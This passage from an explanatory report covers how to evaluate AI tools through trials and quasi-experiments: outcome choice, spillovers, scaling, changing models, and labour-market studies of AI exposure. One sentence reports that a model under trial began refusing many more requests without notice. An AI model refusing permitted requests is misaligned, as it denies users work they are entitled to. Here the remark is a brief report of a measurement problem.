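Choosing a 20% margin is a value judgement, like choosing the weights in an index. It means accepting up to one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women in return for AI's other advantages, mainly fewer scans to read for radiologists, who are in short supply. Someone who puts more weight on a missed cancer would want a smaller margin, which requires a bigger trial.

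The other results favour AI. Screening caught 80.5% of all known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with the same rate of false alarms. This share can rise simply because screening finds more harmless tumours. That explanation is less convincing here because the improvement was in invasive cancers, not in in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

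### How close each outcome comes to welfare

The outcomes in these trials are at different distances from how well people's lives go.

| Trial | What the researchers counted | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Penda, 2025 | Errors that doctors found in the notes | Whether patients recovered |
| Penda, 2026 | Treatment failures within 14 days | Slow-moving illnesses, and how long people were ill |
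| Turkey | Exam marks without AI | Later schooling and earnings |
| Sierra Leone | Mathematics scores at the end of the trial | Whether the gain lasts, and what pupils can do with it |
| MASAI | Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening | Deaths, side effects of treatment, and what radiologists did with the time saved |

The Kenyan business adviser trial measured revenue and profit, which are closer to welfare than ratings of advice are, and the researchers found harm on those measures.

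Trials often measure outcomes near the top of the chain, partly because they need fewer patients to detect a change in them. Treatment errors occur in about 57% of Penda's visits, and a trial needs only about 800 independent visits in each group to detect a fall to 50%. Detecting five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients takes more than 13 times as many. A team with a fixed budget can therefore almost always get a statistically significant result by choosing an outcome further from the patient's health. MASAI could study a rare outcome because Swedish screening already reaches enough women.

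A smaller team can choose an outcome that matters to patients and varies among all of them, instead of one that happens to 2%. The research assistants in Nairobi phoned nearly every patient twice, and could have asked how many days the illness had kept the person from work, school or household tasks. If the standard deviation among patients is four days, a trial of that size could detect a difference of about seven hours. This would have measured the illness's effect on patients' lives without requiring a doctor to decide whether a treatment had failed.

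## From a trial to a whole population: spillovers, scale and changing models

A trial can measure the right outcome in enough people and still mislead a government about what will happen once the whole population has the AI system. Most trials assume that giving the system to one person does not affect anyone else. Applying the result to a population also assumes that another organisation can deliver the system as well as the trial team did, and that the system and people's alternatives to it will stay the same.

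### When one applicant's gain is another's loss

Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and an agency gives a random half of them an AI tool that improves their applications. Employers hire 15% of the applicants with the tool and 5% of those without it, so the trial finds a gain of 10 percentage points. That is the correct difference between the two groups, but without the tool, employers would have hired 10% of each. The tool raised one group's chances by 5 points and lowered the other's by 5, and total hiring did not change.

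The gap depends on how many people have the tool. If employers are three times as likely to choose an applicant with the tool as one without it, the figures above result when half the applicants have it.

| Applicants with the tool | Hired, with the tool | Hired, without it | Gap a trial would find | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 9.8% | 19.6 points | 10 |
| 25 | 20.0% | 6.7% | 13.3 points | 10 |
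| 50 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 points | 10 |
| 75 | 12.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 points | 10 |
| 100 | 10.0% | – | – | 10 |

The gap is widest when hardly anyone has the tool, which is when researchers usually run trials. If all 100 applicants pay \$20 for it, each has the same chance of a job as if nobody had it, and together they are \$2,000 poorer. Yet each has a good reason to pay, because her chance would fall to about 3% if she were the only one without the tool.

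In standard economic models, firms create more vacancies when job seekers become more effective, so nobody loses. In other models, jobs are scarce, especially in a recession, and some of the jobs that better searchers get would otherwise have gone to other people. Only with data can we tell which kind of model is more accurate in a given place.

### Drawing lots twice

To measure spillovers, researchers can randomize in two stages. They first randomly assign each area a share of people who will get access, for example none, a quarter, half, three quarters or everyone, and then randomly choose who gets it within each area. The biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran worked out in 2008 which effects this design can identify, and Baird, Bohren and colleagues adapted the theory to the methods economists use in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2017).

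Write $Y(t,p)$ for the average outcome of people with access ($t=1$) or without it ($t=0$) in areas where a share $p$ of people have access. Areas where nobody has access give $Y(0,0)$, which is the counterfactual for everyone else. Then

$$\text{direct}(p) = Y(1,p) - Y(0,p)$$

$$\text{spillover}(p) = Y(0,p) - Y(0,0)$$

$$\text{total}(p) = p\,Y(1,p) + (1-p)\,Y(0,p) - Y(0,0) = \text{spillover}(p) + p \times \text{direct}(p)$$

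The direct effect is the difference between people with and without access in the same area, and it is all that an ordinary trial measures. The spillover effect is the change for people who did not get access. The total effect is the change in the average over everybody, so it is the one to use when judging a population's welfare. When half of the applicants use the tool, the direct effect is +10 points, the spillover effect is −5 points, and the total effect is −5 + 0.5 × 10 = 0.

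Researchers use the word "total" inconsistently. The total effect above follows Baird and colleagues' definition, but Hudgens and Halloran called it the "overall" effect. Hudgens and Halloran's "total" effect compares people who have access with people in areas where nobody does. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, which reports a trial in Honduran villages, uses "total" in the same way. In the job example, "total" in that sense would be +5 points, which a reader could mistake for the effect on the whole population.

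Spillovers can also make a trial understate a benefit. Baird and colleagues give the example of drugs for intestinal worms. Where infection is common, people who take the drug soon catch worms again from their neighbours, so treated and untreated people in the same village differ little, even though treating almost everyone may work well. A trial that compares maize growers with and without a farming chatbot will also miss part of the gain if those without it copy neighbours who have it.

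Even when spillovers seem helpful, the direct effect of an intervention is not always a lower bound on its total effect. Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated epidemic in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes due to Infectious Disease Interventions*. The deaths that vaccines prevented by protecting the vaccinated were a lower bound on all the deaths they prevented, provided that the virus and the vaccine's protection stayed constant. If the virus became more infectious or more deadly over time, this could stop being true.

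The two-lottery design costs a lot of precision. With $C$ areas of $n$ people each, the standard error of the comparison between people with access and people in areas without any is

$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{nC}\left[n\rho\left(\frac{1}{f}+\frac{1}{f_0}\right) + (1-\rho)\left(\frac{1}{pf}+\frac{1}{f_0}\right)\right]}$$

Here $s$ is the outcome's standard deviation, $\rho$ measures how similar people in the same area are, $f$ is the fraction of areas where a share $p$ of people have access, and $f_0$ is the fraction where nobody does. The smallest effect a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 times the standard error. For 5,000 people in 100 towns, with $\rho = 0.05$, the formula gives these results.

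| Design | Smallest effect the trial can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| Half the people in every town get access (direct effect only) | 0.08 SD |
| Half the towns get nothing, and half the people in the others get access | 0.16 SD |
| Towns split evenly between shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% (effect at 50%) | 0.25 SD |

Researchers who mainly want to know how effects change with coverage do better with two widely separated shares, such as 15% and 85%. The design also works only if spillovers stay inside each area. A tool for applying to remote jobs would violate this condition, because its users compete with applicants all over the country.

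### Job counselling in France

The closest real case to the hypothetical applicants is a French government programme that offered intensive counselling to young people with at least two years of higher education who had been looking for work for six months or more. Private agencies received up to €2,100 per person, most of it only if the person found a job lasting at least six months and stayed in work for that long.

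Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, first randomized the share of eligible job seekers who would be offered counselling in each of 235 local job markets, then randomized which individuals got the offer. Eight months later, among people who had not been working at the start, those offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those not offered it in the same areas. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have one than similar people in areas without the programme. Compared with people in areas without the programme, an offer raised the chance of a long-term job by only about 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. According to J-PAL's summary, even the gap between the two groups in the same areas had disappeared after a year.

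Counting the effect on other job seekers greatly changes the estimated cost-effectiveness. A comparison within the same areas suggests that 57 extra people found long-term jobs for every 1,000 who took up the counselling. That works out at roughly €10,000 per job, which is expensive for finding work a few months sooner. A comparison with areas that had no programme gives only 36 extra jobs. There were also about 2,300 untreated job seekers for every 1,000 participants, and an estimated 48 of them missed out on a job because of the programme. The best estimate is therefore a net loss of 12 jobs, though Crépon and colleagues warn against concluding that the programme reduced employment, because the margin of error includes zero.

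The evidence of displacement is only suggestive. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and the losses did not clearly grow with the share of people who got an offer. That may be because eligible graduates were 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of those graduates with an offer from a quarter to three quarters changed coverage of the whole market by less than 10 points. Workers outside the study, such as those with less education, may also have lost jobs, but the researchers had no data on them.

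The differences between areas make displacement more believable. In depressed areas during the recession that began in 2008, people without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job, while the researchers found no clear loss elsewhere. A model in which jobs are scarce predicts this difference. It does not explain why the losses fell mainly on men, and Crépon and colleagues could not explain that either.

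Researchers are now studying AI versions of such help. J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence (PAIE)* lists a French study by Crépon and others of a machine-learning system that recommends jobs, and an American evaluation of language-model coaching for job applicants from underrepresented groups. If the coaching displaces advantaged applicants in favor of disadvantaged ones, total hiring stays the same, but welfare could still rise under a social welfare function with inequality aversion.

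### Cash in Kenya

Cash transfers in rural Kenya had positive spillovers. The charity GiveDirectly gave about \$1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, and Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, randomized the share of villages in each area that received the money. They divided 653 villages into 68 groups. In about half of the groups, two thirds of the villages got transfers, and in the rest one third did.

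Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they would have otherwise, about the same gain as among recipients. Recipients had spent their money at local shops and mills, whose owners and workers then earned and spent more. Each dollar of transfers raised local economic activity by about \$2.50, while prices rose by only 0.1% on average.

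A trial that compared recipients with their neighbours would have found little difference between them, and a government might then have cancelled a programme that helped both groups. Randomizing whole villages would not have solved the problem, because the effects crossed village boundaries. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages.

The 2.5 figure measures economic activity, not welfare. Egger and colleagues point out that extra income is worth less to people if they work longer hours to earn it. Here, most of the gain seems to have come from businesses using spare capacity. The average non-farm business had only 1.9 customers an hour and could serve more without hiring staff or raising prices. The money also came from donors outside the region, whereas a national programme would have to raise it through taxes. An AI tool that raised farmers' incomes might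 set off a similar chain of spending in such villages, but subscription fees to a foreign developer would take money out of the local economy.

### When somebody else runs the programme

Scaling up a programme usually changes who runs it. A non-profit in western Kenya had raised pupils' test scores by giving schools extra teachers on short-term contracts, and the government then planned to hire 18,000 such teachers nationwide. Tessa Bold and colleagues built a trial into the expansion, randomly assigning schools to get a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, through the Ministry of Education, or not at all (*Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, 2018).

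Scores rose by almost 0.2 SD where the charity ran the programme but did not rise where the ministry ran it, although the contracts were identical. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues attribute it mainly to political and bureaucratic opposition, which delayed the programme and changed how teachers understood the contract.

*From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains why a trial's results may not hold at scale. A large programme can change prices and wages, create spillovers and provoke political opposition. It may also reach places unlike those in the trial, and the partners who volunteer for trials tend to be unusually capable. The paper's main example is a method used by the Indian organisation Pratham, which teaches children according to what they already know instead of by grade. The method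 had worked well when Pratham ran it, but several attempts to bring it into government schools failed. Those failures showed what to change, and two revised versions succeeded. In one, schools set aside a fixed hour of the day for the method and government supervisors supported the teachers. In the other, Pratham's team ran short, intensive camps in the schools.

AI systems may depend even more on who runs them. The Center for Global Development suggests that the team delivering an AI product may matter more than the choice of product, since a skilled team keeps fixing and adapting it. Penda's clinicians in Nairobi left many of the AI's alerts unresolved until the company started coaching them, and a ministry might not pay for that coaching. Yet only 10.7% of the AI trials in the largest economics registry involve a government, compared with 14.1% of all trials there.

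Technology also depends on things that a trial team provides without thinking about it. In *How AI can put 20 years of development evidence to work* (Phillips and Dhaliwal, 2026), J-PAL's director Iqbal Dhaliwal recalls that the One Laptop per Child programme failed because schools lacked technical support, suitable lesson plans or even electricity. He argues that a farming app has to work for someone who may have no device or reliable connection and may not trust the app without the adviser she has known for fifteen years. An agency that dismisses its field advisers to pay for a chatbot could therefore lose the support that made the chatbot work in the trial.

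### Models that change during the trial

AI models change faster than contract teachers do. In its registry count, the Center for Global Development found that 741 AI trials had an average planned length of 11.3 months. Leading developers release more than three generations of models in that time. Publication then takes longer still. The count includes any study whose description mentions terms such as "machine learning" or "image recognition", so some of the systems probably change more slowly than chatbots do.

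A model can also change during a trial without the researchers knowing. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of language models. One had noticed a model begin to refuse many more requests, though its name hadn't changed, and could no longer get the earlier version. If every participant gets an update at the same time, the comparison between the groups remains valid, but it measures the effect of access to a changing system over a particular period. If some participants get the update earlier than others, it is unclear what the trial has measured.

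Some of the interviewees recommend that researchers ask the developer to keep one version available until the trial ends, which makes the result easier to interpret and reproduce. But people outside the trial may have stopped using that version by then, so a frozen version is more useful for studying how a design works than for deciding what to buy now.

A trial of an old model may not give a minimum for the good a newer one does, because a more capable model could do less good. Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam without it, and a model that solves more problems correctly might lead pupils to do even less of the work themselves. On the other hand, a better model might give the weaker Kenyan business owners fewer generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise. Findings about design and behaviour, such as whether a tutor gives hints or answers,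 seem most likely to last, but even these can go out of date. The Center gives the example of a trial of text-based AI that took no account of voice, which became available later.

IDinsight recommends repeating the impact evaluation once enough has changed. It suggests checking whether the people or their alternatives to the product are different, whether the product has changed a lot (for example, by adding science to a mathematics tutor), and whether users behave differently, perhaps because the novelty has worn off or because pupils have learned to game the tests. Between evaluations, a team can randomly give users the old or the new version and add the difference to the original result, but the resulting estimate can be badly wrong.

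Suppose a trial finds that an AI tutor raises scores by 0.20 SD compared with no tutor, and a later comparison finds that version B beats version A by 0.05 SD. Adding the two results gives version B an estimated gain of 0.25 SD over no tutor. If pupils without the tutor have since started using free chatbots that raise their scores by 0.15 SD, version B's advantage over them is now 0.10 SD. Comparing versions cannot detect this change because every pupil in the comparison has the tutor.

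### Control groups that find their own AI

People in an AI trial's control group can often open a similar system on their phones, whereas patients in a drug trial's control group usually cannot get the drug. The Center for Global Development compares running an AI trial to randomizing internet access in a country where more people get online every month.

Suppose 60% of maize growers with access to a new chatbot use it, while 25% of the control group use some other AI system that works equally well. Let the true effect of using AI be \$40 a season. The trial then measures

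$$(0.60 - 0.25) \times \$40 = \$14$$

instead of the \$24 it would have found if nobody in the control group had used AI. If 60% of the control group used AI, the measured effect would be zero, however much good AI did. The smaller gap in use also makes the effect harder to detect. To find \$14 as reliably as \$24, the trial needs almost three times as many growers.

An agency deciding whether to pay for the chatbot should want the \$14 figure, because growers could now use other AI systems without it. Someone who wants to know how much AI has done for growers needs the \$40 and the share of growers who use AI. Dividing the \$14 by the 35-point gap in AI use recovers the \$40, but only if the two systems are equally good and the growers who use AI because of the offer are typical.

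Paskov and colleagues report several ways to limit or detect AI use in a control group. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops, block websites, schedule the groups at different times, or let participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they used AI. Some interviewees suggest removing participants who broke the rules, but this partly undoes the randomization, since people who seek out AI on their own probably differ from those who don't. A ban also makes the control group live without AI, which few people may still do. For a welfare evaluation, it is usually better to let the control group use AI as they normally would and regularly ask both groups which AI systems they use and how often.

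### Testing the version that people will get

The Center for Global Development proposes adding a third arm to AI trials, an idea it takes from the economist John List. One group gets nothing new, another gets the best version of the programme, and the third gets a version that would be feasible at scale. That version might use a cheaper model, one that runs on most phones, or an ordinary official in place of a specially trained one. Bold and colleagues' trial had this design, with the ministry's teachers as the third arm. If they had tested only the charity's version, they would have recommended a national programme that had no effect.

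Splitting the same participants among three arms instead of two makes each comparison about 22% less precise, so adding a third arm without losing precision takes 50% more participants. Showing that the cheap version is worse than the best one takes even more, because the difference between them is smaller than the effect of either. A funder who can afford only two arms should probably drop the best version, since few people will ever receive it.

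The Center also wants researchers to share results earlier. It proposes a registry where they would upload their results before writing a paper, and another for pilots that never became trials, with prizes for registering them. Teams would record which model they used, how much it cost to run and how much they had improved on the basic model. Readers could then judge how a trial relates to current models. A shared record would also reduce duplication, which has been a serious problem before. In 2012 Uganda's government halted new mobile health pilots because there were so many.

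### Can trials answer the largest questions?

Even a perfect set of trials might leave out what matters most. In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, Hanney, who co-wrote the Center's registry study, supports trials of particular AI tools but thinks the discipline's habits make it poorly suited to the big questions. He asks what will happen to countries such as Pakistan and the Philippines if AI replaces the call-centre and freelance work they export, and which industries will then offer poor countries a first step towards growth. He also asks how governments that capture none of AI's profits could pay for social protection.

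A lottery cannot answer these questions, because a trial needs people the change does not reach. Wages, prices and trade connect everyone in a country, so for a change on that scale the whole country counts as one area, and the two-lottery design needs many. Hanney wants economists to build models of whole economies, write scenarios and track how AI spreads. He would accept views that economists hold with 70–80% confidence, instead of the 90–95% they usually want before submitting a paper, because he thinks technologists who know less about poor countries will otherwise dominate the debate.

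The argument for running imperfect trials rather than waiting for a perfect method is that governments and charities are already choosing AI products. J-PAL argues that without rigorous evidence, companies and regulators lack the information to secure the benefits and guard against the harms. IDinsight adds that trials give funders an estimate of cost-effectiveness and can reveal unintended consequences. Scenarios would not have shown that the Kenyan AI business adviser hurt weaker businesses.

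Hanney's line between small and large questions is also less fixed than his title suggests. Egger and colleagues estimated a macroeconomic quantity by randomizing whole groups of villages. Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez used the French trial's estimates in the kind of model Hanney wants, to work out how generous unemployment benefits should be when job seekers compete for scarce jobs. They concluded that benefits should replace about 10 percentage points more of a worker's lost wages than the standard formula implies. Trials can measure how workers in one town respond, and a model can then combine those responses to estimate the effect across a country. The model's assumptions still need checking, and no trial can check all of them.

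Experiments across many areas are expensive, and AI developers have begun to pay for them. The Center for Global Development reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed \$200 million through its Economic Futures Research Fund to large randomized trials of ambitious pilots and programmes. Not all of the trials will involve AI, and the Center expects many to test new forms of redistribution and other policies for an economy that AI has transformed. The report names no trial that the fund has started.

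The transfers in the Kenyan study came to a little over \$10 million, so the fund could support several experiments of that size. Since the money comes from an AI company, researchers will also need independence. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommends securing the right to publish by contract, though the more a team needs the developer, the less it can negotiate.

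## Evidence from rollouts that nobody randomized

Most AI systems reach the public without random assignment. A company releases a product to everyone on the same day, or a ministry starts with whichever schools are ready. Researchers then look for a comparison group that the rollout happened to create, which economists call a quasi-experiment. Quasi-experiments are cheap, can cover a whole country and work for products that no company would withhold from a random half of its customers. But they rely on an assumption about the comparison group that data cannot prove.

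### Difference-in-differences

Suppose an agency launches its maize chatbot in a northern district in 2025 but not in the district to the south. Growers' average incomes are as follows.

| District | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (chatbot from 2025) | \$500 | \$560 | +\$60 |
| South (no chatbot) | \$450 | \$490 | +\$40 |

The North's growers earned \$60 more than the year before, but the South's growers also earned more, perhaps because the rains were good. In 2025 the North was \$70 ahead of the South, but it had already been \$50 ahead. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one change from the other:

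$$(560 - 500) - (490 - 450) = \$20$$

The \$20 is the chatbot's effect only if incomes in the North would otherwise have risen by the same amount as in the South. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. With $Y(0)$ again standing for income without the chatbot, it is

$$E[Y_{2025}(0) - Y_{2024}(0) \mid \text{North}] = E[Y_{2025}(0) - Y_{2024}(0) \mid \text{South}]$$

The two districts can have different incomes, as long as those incomes would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody can observe the North's 2025 income without the chatbot. Researchers instead look at earlier years. If the North had been gaining \$15 a year on the South since 2020, \$15 of the \$20 would probably have appeared anyway. If the gap had been steady, the estimate is more believable, but a new road that opened in the North in 2025 would still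 distort it.

The answer also depends on whether we assume that the two regions would have grown by the same number of dollars or by the same percentage. The South's income grew by 8.9%. If the North's income would also have grown by 8.9% without the chatbot, it would have reached \$544, and the effect is \$16.

### When places join at different times

Many rollouts happen in stages, which gives researchers several launch dates to study. Staging also creates a bias that economists overlooked for years. Suppose the chatbot raises a grower's income by \$10 in its first season and by \$30 in its second, as people learn to use it. The North gets it in 2025 and the South in 2026, and nothing else changes.

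| District | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (chatbot from 2025) | \$500 | \$510 | \$530 |
| South (chatbot from 2026) | \$450 | \$450 | \$460 |

In 2025 the North gains \$10 and the South gains nothing, so comparing them gives the right answer of \$10. In 2026 the South gains \$10 when it gets the chatbot, while the North gains another \$20. If researchers use the North as the comparison group for that year, the chatbot seems to have cost the South's growers \$10.

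The standard regression for staged rollouts averages the two comparisons and gives an effect of exactly zero, although the chatbot helped every grower in every season. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon set out the general problem in 2021. Newer methods, such as one by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, compare new adopters only with places that do not have the product yet. In this example, that leaves only the 2025 comparison. Once the South has joined, nobody can measure the \$30 gain in the chatbot's second season. This bias is especially likely with AI systems, because users get better at using them and developers keep updating them.

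A government that stages a rollout can avoid much of the trouble by choosing the order well. Estonia announced its AI Leap programme in early 2025, planning to start that autumn with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades and to add vocational schools a year later. Vocational pupils are a poor comparison group because they differ in age, background and what they study. Evaluators would have had a much better comparison group if half of the general schools had waited a year.

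### Facebook and students' mental health

Facebook's early spread shows how much researchers can learn from a staged rollout. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and added other colleges in batches, and at first only people with a college email address could join. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the launch dates with a national survey that had covered students' mental health since before Facebook existed. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same months at colleges still waiting for it.

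Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 SD, which the researchers put at about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The evidence suggested that unfavourable comparisons with other students were a cause, and the effects were larger among those who might feel left out, such as students living off campus. The main result held when the researchers used newer methods for analysing staged rollouts.

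Because this study compares whole colleges, it captures effects that Facebook could have had on students who never joined, such as a student whose friends began organising parties there. Many trials miss these effects, including those that pay a few people to leave Facebook while their friends stay on it. The survey also measured something closer to welfare than use or popularity, by which Facebook was hugely successful.

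The result still depends on parallel trends. Facebook went to more selective colleges first, so the design would fail if their students' mental health was getting worse for other reasons when Facebook arrived. That is less likely when several batches of colleges show the same pattern at different dates. The Facebook of 2004 was also much simpler than today's and had no news feed, so the estimate does not carry over directly to current social media, let alone to chatbots.

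### Thresholds and synthetic controls

When a programme has an eligibility cutoff, researchers can compare people just on either side of it, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a ministry offers an AI tutor to pupils who score below 40 on a screening test. On an exam at the end of the year, pupils who scored 39 on the screening test average 54, while those who scored 40 average 50. Pupils one point apart on the screening test have similar ability, so the 4-point difference is probably the tutor's effect. Comparing all the tutored pupils with the rest would make the tutor look harmful, because the tutored pupils average 45 on the exam and the rest average 65.

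The design fails if people can manipulate their position, for example if teachers mark a few pupils down to get them a tutor. An unusually large number of pupils scoring 39 would be a warning sign. Even when the design works, it measures the effect only near the cut-off, and a tutor might not help a pupil who scored 10. It also needs many people near the cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues used this design to estimate the effect of Wisconsin's dropout warnings, and their estimate was imprecise even with nearly a decade of data.

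GitHub, which hosts software projects, created a similar cut-off when it gave free access to its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to open-source developers who ranked highly enough on an internal list. Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues used the cut-off to study how AI changes developers' work. According to Will Rinehart's testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), developers with Copilot spent more time on code and less on managing projects, and less able developers shifted the most. A further study would have to establish whether this left them better off.

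If only one city or country adopts a system, researchers can compare it with a weighted average of several others. Alberto Abadie and his colleagues developed this method, called synthetic control, and used it to evaluate a tobacco control programme that California's voters approved in 1988. They compared California with a weighted average of Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah, because no single state had a similar smoking trend. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person each year than this average predicted.

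The same method would work for the maize district if two other districts, P and Q, had no chatbot.

| District | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (chatbot from 2025) | \$500 | \$520 | \$540 | \$580 |
| P | \$460 | \$470 | \$490 | \$500 |
| Q | \$560 | \$595 | \$615 | \$640 |
| 60% P and 40% Q | \$500 | \$520 | \$540 | \$556 |

The mix matches the North exactly for three years, so the \$24 gap in 2025 is the estimated effect. To see whether chance could explain it, researchers repeat the exercise for each district without a chatbot, as if it had launched one. If many of these districts show gaps as large as \$24, the North's gap is weak evidence of an effect. With 19 such districts, the North would have the largest gap by chance 1 time in 20, so the test can't give stronger evidence than that. The method also needs places without the product, which are hard to find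 when a chatbot launches across most of the world at once.

### Young Americans in exposed jobs

OpenAI released ChatGPT to all American workers at once in November 2022. Labour economists therefore compare occupations by their exposure to AI, usually rated by how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or speed up. For example, an accounting clerk is highly exposed and a roofer is not. The less exposed workers serve as the comparison group.

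The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which they updated in August 2026. They use payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They rank occupations by exposure to AI and divide them into five groups.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% since ChatGPT's launch, while employment in the other three has risen by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6%.

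The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. If AI caused the gap, it therefore mostly harmed people who were never hired. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do tasks for them, and was largely absent where they use it to support their own work. Base pay hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns as descriptive facts, not as estimates of AI's effect, because parallel trends may not hold. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, which other changes since 2020 have also affected. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch. Remote work spread, which may have made firms less willing to train beginners. The pandemic also disrupted the education of the people now entering these jobs. The table shows how the gap in employment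 growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes for workers aged 22 to 25 when the researchers account for such factors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| The occupation's sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| How much of the work people do from home | −15.2 points |
| The share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
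| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, though the sensitivity measure comes from pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Education explains about half. With all three adjustments, the data no longer rule out a gap of zero.

It is hard to say which row is best. If graduates' jobs have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, adjusting for education is right and the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But language models are especially good at the written, teachable knowledge that people acquire at university, so a high share of graduates may be part of what makes a job vulnerable to AI. Adjusting for it would then remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

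*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a "triple difference" to deal with some of these problems. It takes the gap between exposed and other jobs among young workers and subtracts the same gap among older workers, so anything that affects office workers of all ages equally cancels out. The relative decline is again concentrated among the youngest. A general slump in office work is therefore a less convincing explanation, but the method does not rule out shocks specific to young office workers, such as disrupted schooling.

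### The decline began before ChatGPT

The most serious problem for a causal reading is that AI-exposed jobs began to deteriorate before ChatGPT appeared. Morgan Frank and colleagues reported this in early 2026 in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see a version of the same pattern in their payroll data. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, because office work survived lockdowns better than restaurants and building sites did. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, 13 of them before ChatGPT appeared.

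Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the pandemic boom had simply unwound, the decline would have stopped once exposed jobs were back at their old position in late 2022. Instead, it continued for more than three years and took them about 17 points below that position. This is a good argument that a temporary boom isn't the whole explanation. However, the pandemic moved the gap between these occupations by 13 points without chatbots, so the gap can change a lot for other reasons.

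The size of the decline also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, the ADP records show the most exposed young workers falling 13 points behind the least exposed. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows them falling 2 points behind, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial firms, and differ most in education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. ADP's clients also tend to be larger than the average firm, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small firms outside the sample.

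### Denmark: people who actually use AI

An exposure rating describes what AI could do in a job, whether or not anybody there uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured use directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, journalism and teaching, and got about 25,000 complete responses in late 2024. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each worker's earnings and hours, and compared users with non-users before and after November 2022.

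Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users without such encouragement. But they had already earned that much more before chatbots existed, so a simple comparison would have wrongly attributed the gap to AI. After subtracting the earlier gap, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

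Work can improve without pay changing, and users at workplaces that encouraged AI did report higher quality and greater job satisfaction. About 85% of users spent some of the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% used it for more breaks or time off. By December 2024, users had also shifted more towards new occupations than non-users had, by about 4% of a full-time job. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, though people often change occupation for better pay, with or without AI.

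As in the United States, employment of young people fell in several exposed Danish occupations, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. About 43% of workplaces did so, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that even the largest effect consistent with their data would have lowered young workers' share of employment by 0.14 percentage points. That share fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024, so firms' use of AI could account for less than a quarter of the fall.

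Three limits make these results more likely to show no effect. Even where employers offered no encouragement, software or training, about 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work, so the comparison is between workplaces with more AI and workplaces with less. The records stop in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since. Everyone who answered the survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so comparing users with non-users cannot detect harm to graduates who failed to get such a job. Only the comparison of workplaces addresses hiring.

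### France: fewer hires and fewer departures

In October 2026, the Banque de France published a study with a similar split, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. It combines official records of hires and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. A language model rated how far AI could do the tasks in each occupation, taking into account the expertise and human contact each task requires. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main figures for people aged 21 to 29, comparing March 2026 with November 2022.

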